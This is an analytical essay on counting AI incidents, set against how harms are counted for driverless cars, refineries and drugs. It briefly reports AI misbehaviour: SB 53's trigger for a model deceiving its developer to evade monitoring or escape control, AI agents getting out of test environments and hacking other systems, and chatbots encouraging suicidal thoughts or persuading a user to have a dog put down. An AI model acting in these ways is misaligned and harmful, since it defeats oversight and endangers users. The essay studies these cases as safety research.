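Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AIID, reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and described four recurring problems: unclear timing, repetition, harm to society as a whole, and missing facts.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is their main example of unclear timing. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, families faced a severe financial burden, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when officials began to use the faulty parts of the algorithm, so nobody can say exactly when the incident started. It has no clear end either, because a family can suffer long after officials drop the accusation.

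The AIID has a single entry for the whole scandal. Its editors could have counted each family as a separate incident, which would have added thousands to the total. Either choice is defensible, but someone comparing annual totals needs to know which one the editors made. Each family suffered a serious loss, but the harm was hard to count because it went on for years and consisted of many official decisions.

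AIID Incident 348, a better example of diffuse harm, concerns a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US presidential election. No viewer could have discovered this from their own screen, because it requires comparing more and less sceptical viewers. A database can therefore record a diffuse harm like this one only after somebody has measured it. Paeth and colleagues think it unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed anyone who received them, so including the incident depends on treating polarised political debate as a harm in itself. The editors do include such cases, though they call them perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare.

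Disinformation campaigns make it hard to decide where one incident ends and another begins. The AIID has an entry for a single deepfake (a fake video or recording made with AI) of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. It also has entries for entire Russian campaigns, because news reports often merge many fakes into one story and leave out the details an editor would need to list them individually.

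Some missing facts are known to a company that doesn't publish them, while others are lost for good, for example because nobody kept the logs. Paeth and colleagues add that it may be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI system, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. They think editors should keep going anyway, since aviation and cybersecurity investigators cope with similar uncertainty. One scheme for coding AIID incidents handles this uncertainty by marking each technical cause as known or potential.

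### Issues and variants

In the first two years of the AI Incident Database (AIID), its editors could only accept a report as an incident or leave it out. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the resulting backlog, which included at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. Those reports had to wait until there was a known case of the system misidentifying someone. The editors could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy and of the right not to suffer discrimination. But an incident was supposed to be something that would not have occurred without AI, and Palestinians might argue that the checkpoints' human operators do the same harm.

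McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a second category, the *issue*, for an alleged harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". The database can then record harms that may already be happening unseen, as well as those that haven't happened yet. The OECD has a similar category called a *hazard*, and the AIID's editors plan to align the two.

They also introduced the *variant*, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. If a checkpoint system misidentified a hundred Palestinians, the first case would be an incident and the other 99 would be variants. Editors then don't have to investigate the same failure a hundred times, and the category also works for a language model that repeats an error for thousands of users. But the number of incidents can be much smaller than the number of times people were harmed. Hoffmann notes that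 one AIID entry may cover a single documented harm or a news story that combines many.

A variant still has to be a separate event, so this category helps record repeated events but not gradual change. An issue could describe the slow narrowing of users' judgement, but a count of issues would measure how many worries people had submitted, not how much harm there was.

### What 499 generative-AI incidents contain

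Li, Bickersteth and colleagues examined incidents involving *generative AI*, which produces text, images, audio or video. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 cases in which a generative system was at fault. They excluded the OECD monitor because it collects cases automatically and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the data, coded the rest independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded up to two harmed groups, up to two harms and every failure that contributed.

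In 301 incidents (60%), the way people used the system was at least partly to blame. The most common failure was malicious use (198 incidents), and many of these cases involved deepfakes. Only 56 incidents involved *hallucination*, in which a model presents a false claim as fact. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfake pornography. A developer who tested only how well a model serves its users would miss most of this harm.

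Only three incidents involved the resources that generative AI consumes, and environmental harms were too rare to include in one of the charts. This doesn't show that the environmental damage is small because, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues warn, databases of single events are unlikely to capture harms that accumulate, such as global warming or a loss of critical thinking. They also chose not to speculate about the long-term effects of the incidents they coded, so they didn't count a copyright violation as a step towards the devaluation of human artists.

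The one harm added to earlier lists is an exception. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission portals. One bad story wastes a few minutes of an editor's time, but journalists can report on a portal closing. Cumulative harm can enter a database when it eventually leads someone to take a visible action.

The 499 incidents may also include harm that never happened. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered, the coders assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The coders treated the decision as a mistake that had seriously harmed the user, although nobody knew whether it was a mistake.

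Li, Bickersteth and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Most of those incidents harmed the person using the system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible given how many of their cases are deepfakes. But they relied on people to classify incidents, while the earlier study used language models, and this could explain part of the difference.

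### A slow process that ended in a death

In October 2026, Jiao and colleagues published a similar study of 1,331 incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They gave each incident one code for harm to the child, one for harm to the wider population and one for the main failure.

Before discussing their disagreements, the coders compared their labels for 150 incidents. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.8, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

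Of the 1,219 incidents with enough information to classify the harm to the child, 475 involved harm to dignity and identity, mostly through sexualised images, 409 involved psychological harm, and 85 involved physical harm. In 779 of the 1,331 incidents, the main failure was in how people deployed or governed the system, while in 196 the model itself malfunctioned. This is a reason to doubt that model tests can prevent most reported harm to children. Jiao and colleagues did not compare incidents with benchmark scores, so the study doesn't show that the systems involved had good test results, although its title might suggest that they did.

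One of their cases concerns a fourteen-year-old boy who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for several months and died by suicide in 2024. They coded the harm as loss of life and the main failure as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", meaning a design that encourages users to treat a program as a person. They point out that a relationship like this can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. The coding records an association and does not establish that the chatbot caused his death.

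The incident database did better here than a test of single messages, because it recorded the outcome of a process that took months. But the case was recorded because the boy died and a newspaper reported his death. Another teenager might withdraw from friends for just as long and never appear in any database.

These records include some slow harms. Addiction or compulsive use was the most common psychological harm, with 79 incidents. But the coders recorded no incidents under desensitisation, erosion of trust in public information or destabilisation of society, although the codebook had categories for them. This may be because the harm didn't occur or because nobody reported it. The coders could also choose only one label of each kind, so they may have preferred a more obvious one. Jiao and colleagues expect that gradual harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are undercounted.

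### Counts without a denominator

Suppose a database has twice as many incidents with a certain kind of AI this year as last year. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why this doesn't show that the AI has become more dangerous. Their argument can be written as

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is exposure (how much people use the system), $h$ is the amount of harm per use, and $r$ is the share of harms that somebody reports. If use triples, harm per use halves and the share reported doubles, $N$ triples even though each use is twice as safe.

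Calculating a rate requires the denominator $E$, which companies seldom publish. Even estimating a trend in total harm requires $r$ to stay roughly constant, but $r$ can change whenever journalists become more interested in a subject. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with reports of side effects.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

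| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in an OECD sample | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| OECD cases left after removing duplicates and general news stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
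| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

The raw entries suggest that the danger grew six- to tenfold. But the estimates put the rise in the total number of harmful conversations at about two thirds, while each conversation became much less likely to go badly. Both results matter, because a parent might care most about the risk in one conversation, while a health service has to deal with the total.

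Mengesha and colleagues based these estimates on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to an estimate of US users of all chatbots, then assumed that 60% of the conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Those percentages come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones go wrong. If they overstate it by the same factor in both years, the direction of the trend is still right. Another weak point is the assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, including the character-based ones popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that the problem was escalating. In the remaining 32%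 of their simulations, the trends were too small to classify.

A single news story can also account for most of a total. An attempt to count the people harmed in the matching AIID entries found 2 in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own estimate of the number of suicidal users and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

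Missing denominators affect counts of every kind of harm, so they don't show a bias against slow or diffuse harm in particular. But they make it easy to misread a growing database as evidence that the harms in it deserve more attention than harms outside it.

### Social harm in the records

In an article republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022), Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database (AIID), reports that an early coding found only 24% of its incidents concerned physical health and safety. Harms to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties made up more than half. This suggests that counting does not draw attention only to crashes and injuries. McGregor concluded that society's usual safeguards, such as laboratory tests and independent certification, were ready only for the physical health and safety incidents.

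In this case, collecting incidents drew attention to harms that traditional safety work had overlooked, including diffuse ones such as gender bias in language models. The later study of children also found far more psychological than physical harm, so the early result was probably not a fluke.

But a harm to civil liberties can be as sudden and as easy to count as a broken leg. Police handcuffed the Baltimore student at a particular time and place, with witnesses. McGregor's categories sort harms by what they damage, not by how widely they spread or how long they take. The coding is good evidence against the idea that incident databases ignore social harm, but weaker evidence about harm that is slow or thinly spread. Hoffmann agrees with the critics about that kind of harm. Her study leaves out harms such as AI's energy use, overreliance on AI in education and the effect of AI companions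 on human relationships because they rarely appear as individual incidents.

### Laws that wait for an incident

A legal definition of an incident decides what a company has to tell the authorities. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to developers of *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four things qualify:

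- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

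A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

SB 53 doesn't require a single mass-casualty event for every report. That condition applies directly when a catastrophic risk materialises and indirectly to deception, which is reportable only if it makes such a risk more likely. One death is enough if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. An autonomous cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 people would pass the mass-casualty threshold, but if a model carried out 60 unrelated attacks in a year and each killed one person, none would pass it alone, although some might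 qualify as a loss of control.

Removing the word "single" would still exclude most of the harms that critics of counting worry about. Weaker judgement and lower trust in the news are neither injuries nor property damage, and advice that slowly isolates people is not on the list of things the model must have done. A developer's report must also give the date of the incident.

California's legislature had reasons to keep SB 53's reporting requirements narrow. It wanted early warning of catastrophes without burdening smaller companies, and developers who face fines need to know what they have to report. The law also requires the largest developers to act before anything has gone wrong, by publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk and regularly sending the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models.

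New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its four triggers, listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, match California's. Its definition of catastrophic risk also opens with the same words as California's (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026), so the single-incident condition probably applies in New York too. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

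The European Union's AI Act is more open to slow harm. Article 3 defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| | Minimum harm | Must the harm come from a single event? |
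|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One death or injury, or none in the case of deception | Only where the trigger depends on catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Probably as in California |
| EU AI Act | One of the serious outcomes above | The definition doesn't say so |

A breach of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, so a case like the Dutch benefits scandal could qualify even though nobody can date its start. But Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident only once they have established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. When harm develops slowly, people usually disagree about that link.

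Mengesha and colleagues complain that the EU definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. There is no duty to combine or publish these reports, so nobody outside would be able to calculate a total, let alone a rate. The AI Act separately requires companies to monitor their systems after release. Like the yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, this duty applies even if no incident has occurred, but the AI Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

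On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These failures are countable, but the Commission's interest in them is weak evidence of a preference for what is easy to count, because a regulator would have good reason to worry about an AI system that breaks into other people's computers even if nobody could say how often it happened.

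In California, a developer might not have to report an escape like this. If nobody died or was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, only the deception trigger could apply, and an agent can leave a test environment without deceiving anyone. A high threshold can therefore exclude discrete, well-documented failures as well as slow harms.

Unlike laws triggered by incidents, US securities law requires listed companies to disclose *material* risks even if no incident has occurred. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, before and after each incident. In half of the cases, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. The filings included the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to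 social systems, such as damage to the information people rely on.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no matching risk in any filing before or after. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to sort both incidents and filings into 24 risk types. The result depends partly on those categories, since the share of incidents whose risk never appeared in filings falls from 50% to 42% with seven broader types.

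If the need for an incident were the main obstacle, social harms should have received more attention in these filings. Allmendinger and colleagues instead argue that when a harm falls on everyone, no single victim can hold the company to account, so the harm never becomes a financial risk for investors. On this view the problem is liability rather than counting, but the two overlap because people can't easily sue over a harm they can't identify in their own case.

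## Accident counts in driving, industry and medicine

Road safety researchers can calculate accident rates because they know roughly how far people drive. AI incident databases have no such denominator. Heavy industry and medicine have also counted accidents for decades, and in both fields people have died from dangers that were missed because the counts were reassuring.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

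The newest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares the crashes Waymo reported over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with the 2023 crash records of human drivers in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It matches the two by place, hour and day of the week.

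| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's rate against matched human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

The matching matters because Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), and human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people driving at Waymo's times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Compared with the unadjusted average, the reduction in injury crashes would therefore be about 70–75%.

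The late-night comparison group includes many drunk drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The existing comparison measures whether the roads are safer than if the current mix of people had driven those miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion and shows how much the result depends on the definition of a crash. The researchers work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Until mid-2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The table applies three definitions to the same 372 driverless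 Waymo crashes, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, however minor | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would certainly or possibly have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those a person would certainly have reported | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

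Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. Somebody who downloaded both datasets and divided crashes by miles would get the top row, but that row isn't evidence that Waymo is dangerous, because it compares scraped bumpers with collisions serious enough for a police report.

Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but in 31 of the 64 crashes its car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Cruise, another driverless taxi company, had 41 comparable crashes, but it didn't publish its mileage in enough detail to calculate a rate. Companies still don't have to publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

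Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to the regulator. But a high share of one type of crash can easily be mistaken for a sign of faulty software. Waymo's running figures show 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than expected from human drivers. These collisions still make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers over the same distance, because other types of crash have fallen even further.

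### Why deaths are hard to count

The rarer an outcome, the more miles it takes to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo's researchers could compare injury crashes after 7.1 million miles but needed far more for serious injuries, which they first reported on at 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). In 2026 Waymo still considered fatal crashes too rare for a direct comparison.

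Suppose a fleet's true death rate is $\lambda$ per mile, and deaths occur independently of each other. The chance of driving $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The US traffic death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show a rate below 1.2, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. One death would raise that distance to about 395 million miles.

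*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before release. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has since driven 271.3 million driverless miles, but largely by running a taxi service rather than by testing before release. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a queue of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A count of Waymo's fatal crash involvements has to include this crash, even though its car was standing still.

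The 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied included no fatal crashes. Human drivers in those cities would be expected to have about 1.1 over that distance, so they would also have had none about one time in three.

The formula also assumes that $\lambda$ stays the same. Waymo's research found that the fatal crash rate on surface streets is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, so miles without a fatal crash in one city are weak evidence about the rate in another. Software updates are a bigger problem, because a company that counted only the miles since its last major update would have to restart its count after each one.

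Most researchers use injuries as a proxy for deaths. This is reasonable if the same mistakes cause both, and for human drivers they often do. The link is less certain for software, which could avoid nearly every ordinary collision and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed.

### Harm without a crash

A driverless car can do harm without hitting anything. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars obstructing its crews. In its report on one of them, the department blamed two stationary Cruise cars for delaying an ambulance whose patient later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had a clear lane. Even if the cars did cause a delay, it would be hard to show that the patient would otherwise have lived. In December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights in the city dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions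 and held up traffic. Incidents like these could delay thousands of people by a few minutes each without changing crash rates.

Regulators have begun to make some driverless-car failures easier to count. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the state. The state's motor vehicle department also proposed in 2025 that companies report stalled vehicles and sudden hard braking.

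In Austin, the school district used cameras on school buses to count about 20 occasions in late 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus. No child was hurt, but the violations led to a federal investigation and a software recall. They were evidence of dangerous behaviour that would have appeared in the crash rate only after a car had hit somebody.

### Injury rates at Texas City

Oil and chemical companies distinguish personal safety from *process safety*. Personal safety covers slips, falls, cuts and similar injuries to individual workers. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks, so that they don't burn, explode or poison people. US companies usually measure personal safety with the recordable injury rate:

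$$\text{injury rate} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The 200,000 hours are what 100 full-time employees work in a year, so a hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers and 40 injuries a year has a rate of 2. The managers install handrails and insist on better boots, and the rate falls to 1. The refinery also has a 2% chance each year of a major explosion. It will probably (90%) get through the next five years without one, and the managers will see only that injuries have halved. By the same calculation as for road deaths, five years without an explosion rule out only rates above about 0.6 a year.

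On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injuring 180. In 2004, the refinery had its lowest injury rate on record, although three workers died in accidents there.

In 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its US refineries. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reached the same judgement that year about BP's Texas City refinery. The board considered injury rates a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, though it did not object to tracking them.

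The board also found warnings that would have been as easy for BP to count as minor injuries, because they were discrete events with dates and instrument readings. Eight serious incidents had involved the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, and in six of them it had released flammable vapour near the ground. In most start-ups over the previous five years, the tower had run with abnormally high levels or pressures.

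The idea that minor injuries predict disasters goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, who in 1931 estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that reducing the small accidents would reduce the large ones in proportion. That may hold for falls from ladders, where whether someone breaks a leg or is unhurt depends on luck. But measures that prevent falls, such as handrails, don't prevent accidents with other causes, such as a faulty level gauge on a tower.

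### Deepwater Horizon and leading indicators

On April 20, 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that BP was leasing from Transocean. They came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That evening, gas from the well exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. Transocean later told shareholders that, by its statistical measures, 2010 had been its best year for safety.

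The Chemical Safety Board also investigated the Deepwater Horizon accident, and criticised the companies and the offshore regulator for relying on injury data when they needed indicators of the risk of a major accident. The presidential commission on the spill found that Transocean had not adequately passed on to the Deepwater Horizon the lessons of a similar incident four months earlier. Gas had entered a well under another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, and the crew had closed the well in time.

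The inquiries into the two disasters show that a site with a low injury rate can still be seriously dangerous, which is enough to make the rate unsafe as the main measure. They don't prove that injury rates are useless. Investigators study sites that have had explosions, and explosions might be more common at sites with bad injury records. Finding out would require comparing many sites over many years.

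After Texas City, both inquiries recommended *leading indicators*, which measure the condition of safeguards before an accident, whereas *lagging indicators* count the harm afterwards. The American Petroleum Institute published a four-tier standard for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. An international industry association followed with a similar standard for drilling in 2011.

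| Tier | What the company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | A leak causes a fire that badly injures a worker |
| 2 | Smaller releases | A leak that someone stops before much escapes |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems | A tower fills beyond its safe limit |
| 4 | Maintenance and discipline | Inspections of safety valves are overdue |

The bad start-ups at Texas City would probably have counted as Tier 3. But companies report publicly only on the top two tiers, so outsiders see the lagging indicators but few of the leading ones. The standard also calculates event rates from hours worked, so a plant can improve its rate by hiring more people.

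Leading indicators can mislead as well. If managers start thanking workers for reporting near misses, the reported number rises even as the plant gets safer. An inspection can be done on time but carelessly. Somebody still has to check whether plants with more overdue inspections have more releases. Even so, the standard fits poorly with a general complaint about counting, because its remedy for a misleading count was largely to count other things.

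### Side effects and rofecoxib

Drug regulators receive *spontaneous reports* from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has done harm. These reports work well for injuries that are rare, sudden and distinctive. In July 1999, US health authorities suspended use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded in on itself, an emergency that tended to occur soon after a dose. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

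A rise in a common illness is much harder to notice than a rise in a rare one. If a new painkiller caused both liver failure and heart attacks, doctors would suspect the drug when a healthy patient's liver failed, but seldom when a 70-year-old had a heart attack.

| Invented example | Liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the drug | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cases with the drug | 51 | 13,000 |
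| Share that doctors report | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Reports if the drug were harmless | 0.1 | 50 |
| Reports received | about 5 | 65 |

Five reports of liver failure would alarm any regulator, but 65 reports of heart attacks would not, even though the drug causes 60 times as many extra heart attacks as liver failures. If the drug were harmless, there would be 10,000 heart attacks instead of 13,000, and doctors would still file 65 reports if they reported one case in 154 instead of one in 200. Each heart attack can be counted and has a time and a diagnosis, but nobody can tell which 3,000 of the 13,000 the drug caused.

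Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a drug of this kind. US regulators approved it in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not settle whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

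A later trial with a placebo group tested whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, following about 2,600 people for up to three years. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 people on rofecoxib had had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo (1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years). Merck had already withdrawn the drug in September 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it. The difference between the groups was only 20 people, but random assignment made it much more informative than thousands of reports without a comparison group.

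Trials are often too small. In the invented example, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would have an expected 130 heart attacks among users and 100 among non-users, and a difference that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. More likely than not, there would be no cases of liver failure. Health records cover far more people. With 200,000 users and 200,000 similar non-users, the expected numbers of heart attacks are 2,600 and 2,000, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. But this comparison depends on the two groups being similar, which is hard to ensure because doctors don't prescribe at random.

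David Graham, a safety reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, and colleagues used linked records from the health insurer Kaiser Permanente to study 1.4 million people who took painkillers of this type. In 2005 they reported that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, its closest rival. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between the drugs because it applies risks measured in trials to the whole country. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build a system for searching such records routinely, instead of waiting for reports.

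### Where the analogy with AI fails

Counting worked in these fields when people kept the definition of an event stable, knew the exposure, had a fair comparison group, and had tested whether minor events predict major harm. AI developers could meet some of these conditions more easily than a refinery can, because they log every conversation and could randomly assign users to different versions of a model. But AI has no close equivalent to several of the things that make the safety of cars and drugs measurable.

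A mile is a crude unit of exposure, but every mile driven carries some risk of a crash. Chatbot messages range from recipe requests to questions about suicide, so harm per message depends heavily on what people ask. Even for driverless cars, matching incidents to exposure is difficult. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from the AI Incident Database by miles driven and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to the human crash rate, but warns against comparing the two. The miles were all driven in California, while the incidents come from several places, and some are near misses or software faults that no human driver would report.

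Human drivers are an obvious comparison group for a driverless taxi. The comparison is less clear for someone who asks a chatbot about a failing marriage, because they might otherwise have asked a friend, a therapist, a search engine or nobody, and the estimated harm depends on which alternative is used. People who never use AI are also a poor control group for measuring its effect on public debate, because that effect reaches them too.

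The painkiller rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, but a chatbot can change several times during a three-year trial. The results would then describe a version that nobody could still use. Researchers might still learn something general about chatbots, as they do about painkillers, but they would have to show that the harm carries over from one model to the next.

The link between minor events and major harm is the least tested. A developer that halves the share of flagged replies may have prevented half of some serious harm, or only minor problems, much as handrails in a refinery prevent falls but not explosions. Refineries could check their indicators against actual explosions, but there is not yet an agreed outcome for testing whether flagged replies predict a slow loss of judgement among users.

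## Whether countable failures draw research away from other harms

Crash statistics and refusal benchmarks can draw research away from slower harms only if something rewards researchers for working on failures they can count. Economists have a standard model of how such rewards shift people's effort.

### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can't measure them all equally well. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills tested and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both could be right, because pay for measured results affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

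The same thing could happen to a safety researcher. In this invented example, the researcher earns a fixed salary, willingly works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how they divide those hours between two topics. The value of the work on each topic is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours on each are worth the most.

| | Hours on countable failures | Hours on diffuse harm | Total value |
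|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, and the employer asks for an even split | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| Bonus for results on countable failures | 50 | 0 | 7.1 |

With the bonus, the researcher works ten more hours but produces a fifth less value. To make up for the abandoned topic, they would have to work 80 hours.

The employer could offer a bonus for both topics, but a poor measure of diffuse harm would make the researcher's income depend heavily on luck. Let each measure equal the hours worked plus a random error, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The bonus per measured hour has to be the same for both topics, since the researcher would otherwise drop the one that pays less. In a simple version of the model, the best bonus is

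$$\alpha = \frac{b}{1 + rk(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}$$

where $b$ is the value of an extra hour, $r$ is the researcher's dislike of risk and $k$ is how quickly extra hours become unpleasant. With $b = 1$, $rk = 1$ and both variances equal to 1, the best bonus is 1/3. If the variance for diffuse harm rises to 98, the best bonus falls to 1/100 for both topics, although the measure of countable failures is as good as before. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of part of the job.

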